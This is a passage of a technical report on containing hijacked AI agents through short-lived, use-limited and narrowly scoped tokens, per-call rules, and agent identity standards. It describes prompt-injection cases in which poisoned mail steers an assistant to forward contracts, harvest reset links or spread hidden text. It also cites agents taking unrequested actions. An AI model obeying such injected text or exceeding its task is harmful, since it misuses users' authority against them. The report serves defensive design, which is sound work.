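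How well this works depends on the hijack. If an attacker has replaced part of the assistant's code, a measurement of the software may reveal the change. But if a poisoned email has steered the assistant, the code, machine and user account are unchanged, so checks on them pass. An issuer could detect this kind of hijack only with evidence about the assistant's behaviour, such as an alert from a monitor like the one Li and colleagues built.

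Suppose that each check had an even chance of catching the hijack, regardless of earlier results. With 15-minute tokens, a hijack that began just after a renewal would last 30 minutes on average, enough for 3,000 calls. With 5-minute tokens, it would last 10 minutes, enough for 1,000. Shorter lifetimes make a large difference here because the checks happen more often. In practice, a monitor that misses an attack once may well miss it again, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

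The issuer could instead ask a person for approval. An OAuth extension called CIBA lets an authorization server send a request to the user's phone, where the user can approve or refuse it without giving the agent a password. Kasselman and colleagues say the approval must go through the authorization server. A confirmation box in the agent's own interface isn't enough by itself. They also admit CIBA doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task, and say this may need further standards work.

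Frequency is a bigger problem, because if the employee had to approve every 15-minute token, she would get 32 requests in an eight-hour day for her mailbox alone. South warns that people who get many such requests will approve them by reflex. Even an attentive employee would have little reason to refuse if all she saw was a request to keep reading mail. It would be more useful to ask her once per task, or before an unusual action, and to show her what the assistant had been doing.

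### Limiting the number of uses

Use-limited tokens avoid some of these problems because the limit doesn't depend on detecting anything. Parakhin credits the idea to the OpenID Foundation paper that South edited, and adds a short proof. If a token allows 50 operations and the agent has used 20 when the issuer revokes it, the agent can perform at most 30 more, however fast it works. It then has to ask for a new token, which the issuer refuses.

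However, the proof covers only calls made after revocation begins. In the example above, the steered assistant would use up a 50-call token every half-minute and receive another until someone noticed the hijack. If revocation began after 120 minutes, the assistant would already have made 12,000 calls, and the limit would allow at most 50 more. The total of 12,050 is only slightly lower than with one-minute tokens.

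An allowance can limit the damage if the issuer doesn't refill it automatically. Ordering paper might take a dozen calls to the mail service. If the assistant received 50 calls for the whole task and needed approval for more, a hijacker could make no more than 50 calls through it, even if the operator never detected the hijack. This is the only remedy considered here that caps the damage from a steered agent without relying on detection.

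Parakhin points out, however, that the limit applies to the number of operations and not to their effect, so a hijacker can choose the 50 most harmful ones. One call might forward a contract or delete a folder. The limit also applies to each permission separately, so an agent with ten use-limited tokens has ten allowances.

In Parakhin's simulation, each agent tracks its own remaining operations. A hijacker who controls the agent's software could ignore that count, so the relying service would have to keep it instead. A large service would need its servers to share the total, the same difficulty Fett and colleagues describe for spotting repeated proofs.

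### What short lifetimes cost

More frequent renewal means more work for the issuer. An agent with a 15-minute token renews it 96 times a day, and an agent with a one-minute token renews it 1,440 times. If 1,000 agents each held one-minute tokens for four services, the issuer would handle 5.76 million renewals a day, or about 67 a second. Parakhin estimates that use-limited tokens add an overhead of 2% of operations at a limit of 50 uses and 10% at a limit of 10, assuming that renewal takes one tick. Below about 5 uses, use-limited tokens lose their advantage over eager revocation.

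Key-binding adds work to every request because the client has to sign a new proof and the service has to check it. If the service requires the proof to include an unpredictable value that the service provides, the client may need an extra exchange to get it, although the service can also send the next value with an ordinary reply.

Outages are a more serious problem, because agents stop working as their tokens expire if the issuer is down. SPIRE renews identity documents at about half their lifetime, according to Encryption Consulting, so a program with an hour-long certificate has roughly 30 minutes left if the issuer is down when renewal is due. On the same schedule, the margin is seven and a half minutes for 15-minute tokens and 30 seconds for one-minute tokens. An operator that shortens its tokens needs an issuer that can recover within that margin.

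Long-lived credentials also cause outages when people forget to replace them. Encryption Consulting cites a 2025 survey by the certificate company DigiCert in which 45% of enterprises reported certificate-related downtime in the previous year, and it names long-lived credentials as a main cause. Both companies sell certificate products or services. Kasselman and colleagues argue that automatic renewal removes the risk of downtime from expired credentials, but the survey figure doesn't show how often automatic renewal fails. Moving to short lifetimes removes many small risks of forgetting but makes systems depend more on the issuer.

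Failed renewals disrupt long tasks the most. South notes that a task may outlast its first access token, so the agent needs a secure way to refresh the token. If renewal requires approval and the employee has gone home, an overnight job stops until morning. The job may also stop partway through a step. For example, if the assistant has ordered the paper but not yet saved the confirmation, it might order again when it resumes.

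Combining the protections can also cause interruptions. Campbell and colleagues explain that a token bound to a certificate stops working when the client changes its certificate. If SPIRE replaces the assistant's certificate every half hour, the assistant needs a new token just as often, even if each token was meant to last all day. The assistant's software can request a new token and try again, but with DPoP it should sign a new proof for each attempt, because a service that rejects repeated proofs may refuse the old one.

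## Delegating only the access a task needs

Short lifetimes and key-binding limit how long a token works and who can use it, but they don't change what it allows. A one-minute token that opens the employee's whole mailbox still gives the assistant far more access than it needs to reorder paper. Narrowing the token to the task limits what a hijacker can do even if nobody notices the hijack.

### The confused deputy

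Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its own legitimate authority on their behalf. The name comes from a 1988 note by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the billing file's name. The compiler then overwrote the billing records, which the user had no permission to change.

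The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file. Nothing in the request showed that the file name came from the user and the permission came from the company.

An agent steered by injected text is a deputy of this kind. The supplier's message names an outside address, and the employee's token lets the agent send mail there. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. They add that the agent needs permission to read the mailbox, which also contains text that may steer it. The agent's position is worse than the compiler's because people can write to the mailbox without an account with the operator.

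Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a thing that also carries permission to use it. If a user had passed the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, the compiler would have written there with the user's permission, and nobody could have made it write to the billing records instead. The equivalent for an agent is a credential that covers only what its current task needs. According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common frameworks for building agents, the frameworks control which tools a model can see but by default don't check whether each call is authorized.

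### One mailbox or one event

Suppose the paper supplier postpones Thursday's delivery. The employee pastes the supplier's message into the assistant and asks it to move the delivery to the new date in her calendar. The message also contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them.

The table compares an assistant that holds a broad mail token with one whose only token lets it change that one calendar event.

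| Injected instruction | Broad mail token | Token for one event |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the supplier contracts | Succeeds | Fails |
| Request a password reset at another service and read the link | Succeeds if the service sends links by mail | Fails |
| Spread the hidden text to colleagues | Succeeds, from her address | May succeed, if their assistants read the event's description |
| Invite an outsider to the event | Fails, unless mail commands can change the calendar | Succeeds if the token covers the guest list |
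| Give a false delivery date | Succeeds by mail to the warehouse | Succeeds |

With the narrow token, a hijacking that could have taken over several accounts causes only a nuisance. The operator could limit the token further, to the event's date and time, and the only remaining risk would be a false date. Restricting permissions can't remove that risk, because the agent's task is to change the date.

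A token limited to a single item, such as one calendar event, is hard to get from today's services. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, mapped the scopes of ten popular applications. Google Calendar had 17 scopes for 37 operations, and none of the scopes limited access to a single event. An operator who wants that limit has to add it somewhere between the agent and the calendar.

### Acting as the user or for the user

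Under impersonation, the assistant receives a token that makes it indistinguishable from the employee. A delegation token identifies both of them, so the calendar service can apply different rules to the assistant and record who did what.

OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020 also known as RFC 8693, supports both. A program sends a token it already has to an authorization server and asks for a different one. This is one way for a tool server to get the separate token it needs for the service behind it. The request has these fields:

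| Field | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | A fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange | The same in every request |
| `subject_token` and its type | A token for the party whose authority the program wants to use | The employee's token |
| `actor_token` and its type (optional) | A token for the party that will act | The assistant's own identity token |
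| `resource` or `audience` (optional) | The service that will receive the new token | The calendar service |
| `scope` (optional) | The access the program wants | Changing events |
| `requested_token_type` (optional) | The kind of token it wants | An access token |

The reply contains the new token, its type, how to present it and usually its lifetime. It also includes the scope if the issuer granted a different one from what the program requested.

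In a delegated token, the `act` claim (a claim is a statement inside a token) names the current actor. If the assistant passes the work to a calendar tool server, the next token can hold one `act` claim inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "employee",
  "scope": "calendar.events",
  "act": {
    "sub": "calendar-tool",
    "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the tool server, and the inner one names the assistant that acted before it. This record is useful to an investigator, but it doesn't restrict anyone. Under the standard, relying services base access decisions on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. A calendar service that follows the standard can therefore still accept this token after the operator has marked the office assistant as hijacked.

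A related claim, `may_act`, names who is allowed to act for the user. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that neither claim narrows access at each step, forbids dangerous combinations of actions, or accounts for what the agent has already done. The issuer can narrow the scope during an exchange, but only if it has a rule for doing so.

### Narrowing without asking the issuer

A macaroon is a token whose holder can narrow the access it grants without the issuer's help. Researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced the format in 2014. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code for a message, but nobody can work out the key from the code.

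Suppose the calendar service creates a macaroon with the identifier `id`, using a secret root key `k` that it never shares. The assistant then adds two restrictions, called caveats, before passing the macaroon to a sub-agent:

```
s0 = HMAC(k,  id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "only event 4471")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "only before 10:30")
```

Each code becomes the key for the next one. The sub-agent receives `id`, the two caveats and `s2`, but not `s0` or `s1`. When it makes a request, the service recomputes the chain from `k` and compares the result with `s2`. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

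The sub-agent can add a third caveat by using `s2` as a key. To remove the time limit, it would need `s1`, which it can't derive from `s2`. If it deletes or edits a caveat, the service's result no longer matches. Access can therefore only shrink as the macaroon passes down the chain.

This protects against a hijacked recipient but not a hijacked sender. The assistant still has `s0`, so hidden instructions can lead it to give the sub-agent the unrestricted macaroon. In Muruaga's design, software outside the model calculates the narrower access at every step, so the model doesn't choose how much access to pass on.

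A service also needs to define what counts as "narrower" when a chain uses readable permissions instead of macaroon caveats. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose chained tokens signed with private keys. In their example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and the coordinating agent gives a flight agent $1,500 and permission to hold seats but not buy them. A service can easily check that $1,500 is less than $5,000, but for other permissions, they say, the check depends on the field. They have not tested the proposal.

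An agent that narrows its token offline can create restricted tokens for a hundred sub-agents without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is down. But the issuer then has no record of these tokens, can't refuse any of them, and can't apply a new company policy to them. Subramanian and Sengupta say that if services also check tokens entirely offline, revocation becomes extremely hard or even impossible. They prefer an online validity check, despite the added delay.

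With token exchange, the issuer approves each delegation, so it can track them and stop the next one. However, each step requires a network request and depends on the issuer being available. An operator could combine both methods by requesting a short-lived token from the issuer at the start of a task, then narrowing it offline for sub-agents that finish within minutes. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that chooses scopes by comparing their meaning with the task and then enforces them with macaroons. The cryptography prevents access from growing as it is delegated, but it doesn't correct a scope that was poorly chosen at the start.

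### Permissions for one task

Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope to choose the scopes automatically. It is also a credential broker, a program that makes calls for the agent without giving it the real credentials.

1. The user makes a request, and the agent submits a plan listing the operations it wants to perform.
2. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan, taking earlier grants into account.
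3. If the plan needs new scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
4. The agent receives a session token that works only with MiniScope.
5. The agent attaches this token to each call. If the granted scopes cover the call, MiniScope replaces the session token with the user's real credential and forwards the request.

If hidden instructions make the agent print its session token, a thief can use the token only by reaching the broker, and only within the granted scopes. The operator can also end the agent's access to every connected service in one place. But an attacker who takes over the broker gains every user's credentials, so the broker needs stronger protection than the agents it serves.

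Other brokers limit each approval to a single action. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, in which a custodian holds the credentials. The user approves an operation written in a standard form, and the custodian carries out only that operation. Subramanian and Sengupta propose a credential wallet that runs as a separate process the model can't read. The wallet gives the same reply to every refused request so that an attacker can't learn its rules by trial and error.

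Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that a credential missing from an agent's context cannot be misused. This is true only if the agent has no way to use the credential. If a broker uses the credential on the agent's behalf, a hijacked agent can still misuse it by sending the broker a harmful but permitted request.

*MiniScope* measures how well its system minimises permissions, but not how many attacks the system stops or how many tasks the agent completes. The paper applies its method to the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered and identifies six that requested more permissions than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, which advertised only reading mail, requested scopes that allowed 50 operations when scopes allowing 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting mail.

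The researchers also had language models choose the scopes. The best commercial models found the smallest set for 70–83% of requests, and the open models for 20–34%. Most of the commercial models' errors granted too much access rather than too little. For tasks across several applications, an agent without protection took 4.91 seconds, MiniScope took 5.23 seconds, and a version that used GPT-5 to choose the scopes took 20.50 seconds. These times exclude the wait for a person to answer a prompt.

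MiniScope ranks scopes by how many operations they allow, which is a weak way to find the "smallest" set because an operation counts the same whether it reads one event or a thousand. Google's scope for reading only the events on calendars a user owns works with more operations than its scope for reading events in general, so MiniScope ranks it as broader. The solver may therefore choose the general scope, which reaches more of the user's events. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles such choices with a cost formula and does not discuss whether its answer is the only smallest one. Two sets of permissions can each be enough for a task without either containing the other, and someone then has to decide which is less dangerous.

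### Rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the details of each tool call as well as its type. A rule might let the assistant send messages to only one recipient, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. This default matters because lists of forbidden commands are easy to get around. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which automated attempts could bypass 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass.

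A language model writes Progent's first set of rules from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. As the agent works, the model can propose changes. A solver, a program for logical proofs, checks whether the new rules would permit any call that the current rules forbid. Someone has to approve the change if they would; otherwise it takes effect at once.

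In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's weekly email says. Progent's first rules let the agent search only for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post messages. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, Progent limits messages to that name. The agent then reads another email with an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Forwarding requires permission to send mail, which the agent doesn't have, so the rules block it unless the approver agrees.

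After Slack is approved but before recipients are restricted to the user's name, the rules permit messages to anyone. If an injected instruction to send a message arrives in that interval, it needs no extra permission and the solver does not reject it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted instructions. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed about as many legitimate tasks. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

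Muruaga tested software outside the model that checks every tool call against the session's history, permitted scope, declared purpose, budget and list of actions that must not occur together. To keep the test from depending on whether a model falls for an attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of AgentDojo tasks and attacks.

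| System | Attacks that succeeded, without and with protection | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Not measured | Up to about 7% more time, and prompts on 18–60% of simulated requests |
| Progent | AgentDojo: 39.9% and 1.0% | Approval for 6% of rule changes |
| Bounded Agents | Data or money sent out: 75–100% and 0%. Deletion: 38.6% and 4.0%. Unwanted changes: 90.5% and 12.1% | 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks completed with human approval, 13.9 without |

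The unprotected rates differ mainly because Muruaga assumed a fully hijacked model, whereas GPT-4o resisted many of the attacks in the Progent test. When Muruaga ran both systems under matched conditions, both blocked every attack. Progent completed 88.5% of the office tasks and Bounded Agents 86.7%, with a similar gap in banking. Muruaga wrote separate Bounded Agents rules for each benchmark domain, so the results show what well-fitted rules can do, and a company would have to write its own.

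On an idle machine, 99% of the checks took 0.24 milliseconds or less, not counting the network or the model. Unfinished tasks are a larger drawback than this delay. On the office tasks, completion fell from 96.2% to 86.7% when a simulated person could approve blocked actions, and to 81.5% when nobody could.

### Harm within the permitted scope

A permission system cannot block an attack that uses only the access the task requires. In Muruaga's test, 30% of the attacks that tried to create unwanted calendar events still succeeded, because the agent had a legitimate reason to create events. On InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks, the same system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the attacks that tried to do direct harm with a single permitted action.

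*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proves that an agent's effects can stay within a limit set by its user if a monitor outside the agent controls every protected action. The paper notes that a permitted action may still not serve the user's intent, and that information may flow between two permitted actions. It is also hard to ensure that the monitor sees every protected action. For example, Progent's simplest installation, a proxy between the agent and its tool servers, misses tools built into the agent.

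The usual reply is to check more details, such as the recipient, amount or file. In the delivery example, a rule could require the new date to fall within the next two weeks. This catches obvious errors but not a plausible false date, which only the employee or the supplier could spot. Declaring a session's purpose also helps, and it accounts for most of the drop in deletions and unwanted changes in Muruaga's test.

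Agents also exceed their task without any attacker. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents given realistic instructions took harmless but unrequested actions at a rate of up to 17.1%. Rashidi also found that none of the access-control papers in a survey of 39 works addressed such actions.

### Permissions that combine badly

Some attacks, such as mailing out the supplier contracts, need two permissions that are each reasonable alone. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) builds on the Agents Rule of Two, a guideline that forbids an agent to combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to send information out or change something. The assistant breaks this rule whenever it reads the supplier's mail while it has access to the contracts and can send a reply.

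Removing one permission halfway through a task isn't enough, because the agent may still have the contracts in its context. The proposal therefore treats these properties as lasting for the whole session. An agent that has read sensitive data counts as holding it until the session ends and the operator discards its context, even if it has lost access to the files. Sub-agents inherit the same restrictions. The issuer opens a new session only when the owner starts a task, so the agent can't clear its history by requesting a new session.

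Muruaga's list of forbidden combinations works similarly. It can also block longer sequences, such as reading a secret, writing it to a shared file and then sending that file to a colleague. Its proof holds only if the list is complete. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair for the InjecAgent test, successful data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. An attacker can also read data in one session and send it in another, because the history covers only one session. A task that explicitly calls for both actions in a pair can lift the ban on that pair, which removes the protection from the tasks that most need it.

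Information-flow control tracks the data an agent handles rather than the permissions it holds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes Fides, a system that labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and uses the labels to enforce rules. The assistant could then use the same mail token to send a stranger a public price list but not a contract. Shi and colleagues point out that someone has to label the data sources first. A wrong label can let the contract out or block an ordinary reply.

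### Users who approve everything

Every system that lets an agent ask for more access relies on someone to refuse bad requests. Approval fatigue, the reflexive approval that South warned about, weakens this safeguard. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, about 500 requests, with several kinds of user. Prompting on 18–60% of requests would mean roughly one to three prompts a day. A simulated cautious user needed a quarter as many confirmations as with a prompt for each type of operation. But a language model or a fixed rule stood in for the user, so the experiment measured how often prompts appear, not how carefully a tired person reads them.

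A permission prompt that bundles several permissions can make a bad decision likely. In MiniScope's example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email, and hidden text in the email adds an instruction to delete it. The agent then requests full Gmail access, which covers both sending and deleting messages. Refusing stops the whole task, including the reply, so a user who wants the reply sent has a good reason to approve. Asking for each permission separately would let the user approve only the reply, but it would add another prompt.

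Progent's main results assume a user who accepts every request for wider access, and attacks still succeeded only 1.0% of the time on AgentDojo. The solver blocked nothing in this setting. The protection came from the language model that wrote the rules, which rarely proposed the access an attacker wanted. An attacker who fooled that model would face no other obstacle. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every request to widen them, the attack success rate fell to zero.

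One option is to ask for approval less often. Only 6% of Progent's rule changes widened access, so a reviewer could ignore the rest. Another is to let a classifier, a model trained to sort requests, handle routine decisions. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Anthropic's classifier reduces the number of prompts but missed 17% of 52 selected actions in which an agent had gone too far. Muruaga reserves approval for actions that are irreversible, far-reaching or sensitive, and ties each approval to the exact action and its details, so a hijacker can't reuse an approval for one payment to make another.

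People also approve too much when they have too few choices. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval. The reviewers suggest staging an agent's file changes so that the user can inspect and undo them. This works for files, but users can't undo an email after a stranger has received it.

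### Tasks whose needs emerge along the way

Zhou and Zhang point out that when an agent learns what a task needs only as it works, the first grant has to let it find out what the task involves while still limiting what it can do next. "Do what Alice's email says" is an extreme case, because the email that defines the task is in the same mailbox as an attacker's message.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that predicts what access a task will need and sets a limit for the whole task before it sees any project files or tool results. Sub-agents can receive only access that falls within this limit. Because the limit is set first, injected text can't influence it. Legitimate information can't either, so an agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another folder has to stop or ask a person.

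The initial guess may be good enough for many tasks. Progent's first set of rules, without later changes, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. But the benchmark's requests usually state a clear goal, and real ones may not. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models, when predicting permissions, omitted some that the task needed and granted others that it never used. Telling the model to be stricter or more generous would reduce one kind of error and probably increase the other.

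Access added during a task should be removed when it is no longer needed. Rashidi describes PORTICO, which issues a separate, time-limited permission for each subtask and withdraws it as soon as the subtask ends. The office assistant could receive access to the purchasing account after finding the quote and lose it once it has placed the order. If a message then hijacked the assistant while it was saving the confirmation, the assistant could no longer order anything.

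## Proposals for verifiable agent identity

Narrow permissions limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, but someone still has to stop it. A service can block the agent without blocking anyone else only if it can recognise the agent's requests. An ordinary OAuth connection already identifies the program making a request. But some agents use an employee's own login or browser session, or an API key shared by several programs, and the service then can't tell the agent's requests from those of the employee or the other programs.

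With a verifiable identity, a service would use a digital signature to confirm that the caller is an AI agent, which agent it is, who operates it and for whom it is acting. Many websites now try to keep bots out by checking the program name sent with each request, but a program can send any name.

### Refusing one agent without its user

Suppose 200 employees have connected their mailboxes to an office assistant, and a message containing malicious instructions hijacks it while it is working for one of them. The number of employees who lose access depends on what the mail provider can recognise.

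| What the provider can recognise | What it can refuse | Who loses what |
|---|---|---|
| Only the employee | Everything done in her name | She loses her mailbox |
| Only the assistant | All the assistant's requests | 200 employees lose the assistant but keep their mailboxes |
| The assistant and the employee it acts for | The assistant's requests for her | She loses the assistant but keeps her mailbox |
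| Each task separately | Requests from that task | One task stops |

If the attacker has taken over the assistant's software, or the hidden text has spread to colleagues' mailboxes, refusing the assistant for only one employee leaves the attacker with the assistant's access for everyone else. An operator who doesn't know how far a hijack has spread should refuse the assistant everywhere and then restore it user by user.

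When a hijack is clearly confined to one user, revoking the agent's access for that user alone can save time because it needs less discussion. In the earlier example, 30 of the 85 minutes passed between the alert and the order to revoke. An administrator who could block the assistant for one employee might do so as soon as the alert went off, which would cut the total to 55 minutes. Verifiable agent identity may also speed up detection. The security company Red Canary considers telling agents apart from people and other software fundamental to detecting and responding to an attack.

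Identity also helps an investigator tell the agent's actions apart from the user's. Kasselman and colleagues would require every audit record to include the agent's identifier, the user it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time.

### Three tokens for one delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed one of the more detailed designs. It builds on OpenID Connect, the addition to OAuth that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. The OpenID provider, the company that confirms a person's identity, would also confirm the identity of agents.

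The employee first signs in to the provider. She then registers the assistant there, or the assistant's vendor does it for her in the background. Finally, she authorises the assistant to act for her. A service that deals with the assistant can check three tokens:

- **User's ID token.** The provider issues and signs this token, which describes the employee. It is the same token that people already use for everyday logins.
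- **Agent-ID token.** This token describes the assistant. It might contain only a unique identifier, or it might add documentation, known limitations and links to other AI systems.
- **Delegation token.** The employee signs this token to authorise the assistant. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a fingerprint of each, which ties the permission to one person and one agent. It should also state when it expires or where a service can check whether someone has revoked it. It can include the assistant's goal, limits on its scope, and an address for reporting what it does.

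Before granting access, the service checks that the delegation token refers to a valid user and a properly issued agent identity. If someone hijacked the assistant, revoking one employee's delegation would cut it off from her accounts, and revoking its Agent-ID would cut it off from everyone's. The employee could keep using her own ID token in either case.

The design has uses beyond hijacks. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's basic credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can process only text and produces a diagnosis without using the video. If an Agent-ID had included this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. In another example, agents for a hospital and an insurer check each other's identity before settling a claim, so that an impostor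 can't submit fraudulent claims.

The insurer's check would stop an outsider who claims to be the hospital, but not someone who had hijacked the hospital's real agent, because that agent would present genuine tokens.

The delegation token is the most novel part of the design, and probably the hardest to introduce. Employees would need software that holds a signing key for them, and services would need to support a new kind of token. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues avoids both requirements by identifying the agent and the user in an ordinary OAuth access token, which the issuer signs after the user approves the connection.

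### Agent IDs and signed web requests

The Agent-ID token draws on work by Alan Chan, a co-author of the paper. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, linked to information that other parties may need, which could include whom to contact to shut the system down. A mail provider that notices an agent forwarding thousands of messages may not know whom to call, so a working contact could save more time than a faster revocation protocol.

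*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) placed IDs within a larger set of shared systems outside the agents. These systems would attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Both papers are research proposals that leave the standards for others to write.

Web Bot Auth addresses the narrower problem of how a website can recognise a visiting bot. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 IETF standard for signing web requests. The bot's operator publishes a public key on its own website, and the bot signs each request with the matching private key. The visited website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

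Kasselman and colleagues point out that a signature covering only the path of a request leaves out the name of the website. The signer has to add the name, or someone who captured the request could try it on another site.

Web Bot Auth began as a proposal from engineers at Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites, and the IETF set up a working group for it in 2025. Bots sign their requests, and a valid signature shows which operator's key was used. It does not show which user the bot is working for or what task it has, so a website could block all of the operator's bots but could not identify the one hijacked session.

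### The work on standards

The OpenID Foundation paper of October 2025, which South edited, found that existing OAuth standards work well when an agent stays within one organisation and finishes while the user waits. They work less well when the agent works across organisations, runs for a long time or serves several people with different permissions. The paper also warned that vendors might each build their own identity system. Developers would then have to connect to each system separately, and companies would have several security models to defend.

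A badly designed registration system can undermine identity. MCP previously relied on a method that let any program register with a server and receive credentials. This made connecting easy but created large numbers of anonymous clients. If a service refused one, a hijacker could register another.

The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues addresses the OpenID paper's concern about fragmentation. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which gives the draft authors' view, argues that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap, because OAuth, SPIFFE and related systems already provide most of what is needed. The draft combines these systems into what it calls an Agent Identity Management System. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, and requires it to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the identity exists. Relying services must consider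 both the agent and the user when deciding whether to grant access.

IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June 2026 meeting, shows broad support for the work. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is the IETF group that develops identity standards for software. One participant, who also works on MCP, reported that the question of how to authenticate agents came up in every conversation with large companies. But another, Yaron Sheffer, complained that the draft read like a "shopping list of standards" and didn't make clear how the WIMSE and OAuth parts fit together.

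By September 2026, WIMSE had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and renamed it draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The adopted draft is a starting point for the group's work, not a finished standard. The July version, the last under the old name, excludes how to turn a task into a set of permissions and how to write the rules that decide what an agent may do, both of which would help against a hijack.

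*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual draft from Anthropic, adapts this model to platforms that host many agents for each customer. A relying service's issuer would establish trust with the platform once, and the platform could then create agents without registering each one with the issuer. Each agent would get its own identifier, which the platform could never reassign. A service could therefore block a hijacked agent permanently without the block later affecting another agent.

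In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a February concept paper from NIST, asks what information an agent's identity must contain, whether the identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. NIST also asked about controls against prompt injection, and accepted comments until 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an entry in the Identiverse conference programme. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the responses and invites further comments on a rolling basis. NIST also plans a project to demonstrate the technology.

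NIST's question about fixed and task-based identities involves a trade-off. A new identity for every task would let a service stop one task without stopping the others, but it would make it harder for an investigator to connect the same agent's actions across tasks. An operator could get both benefits by giving the agent a stable identifier and adding a separate one for each task.

### Microsoft's Entra Agent ID

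Many companies can't wait for a standard. Microsoft already offers identities for agents in Entra, its service for managing a company's accounts and logins. Each company has its own part of Entra, called a tenant, and large groups may have several.

The system divides an agent's identity into a few parts. A blueprint is a template for agents of one kind, and it holds the credentials they use to prove who they are. An agent identity represents one agent, has its own permissions, and can have a user account with a mailbox. If the operator built the office assistant this way, one blueprint might cover separate agent identities for mail, files and purchasing.

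This division lets an administrator disable the purchasing agent while the mail agent keeps running. It also prevents anyone, including an attacker, from adding a credential directly to an individual agent identity.

However, the blueprint becomes a single point of failure. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) shows that any credential on a blueprint can authenticate as every agent identity made from it. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities per tenant, whereas an ordinary application has one. If three tenants used the same blueprint, one secret could authenticate as up to 750 identities, each with its own permissions. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) also warns that a compromised blueprint may affect every agent identity under it.

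Datadog Security Labs later demonstrated the consequences in a test with two tenants, one for a parent company and one for its subsidiary. The subsidiary had an agent that could issue temporary login codes to employees who were locked out of their accounts. An attacker who controlled the blueprint in the parent's tenant could take over that agent and, through it, the whole subsidiary tenant. The blueprint had no agents in the parent's tenant, so it might have looked harmless there.

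Datadog Security Labs compares the risk of using a supplier's blueprint to the existing risk of trusting another company's application, but with more identities at stake. It explains that the customer can't see or manage the blueprint's credentials. Login records show what type of credential the blueprint has used, but not credentials that an attacker has added and not yet used. Datadog recommends replacing secrets with certificates or other methods that are harder to leak, and creating a local version of a supplier's blueprint where possible.

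A stolen blueprint secret also prevents the operator from stopping the thief by disabling a single agent, which agent identities are meant to allow. If the operator disables only the purchasing agent, the thief can act as the mail agent instead. The operator has to disable the blueprint and every agent made from it, or remove the stolen secret. When the blueprint belongs to a supplier, only the supplier can remove the secret, and the customer has to block the affected agents in its own tenant.

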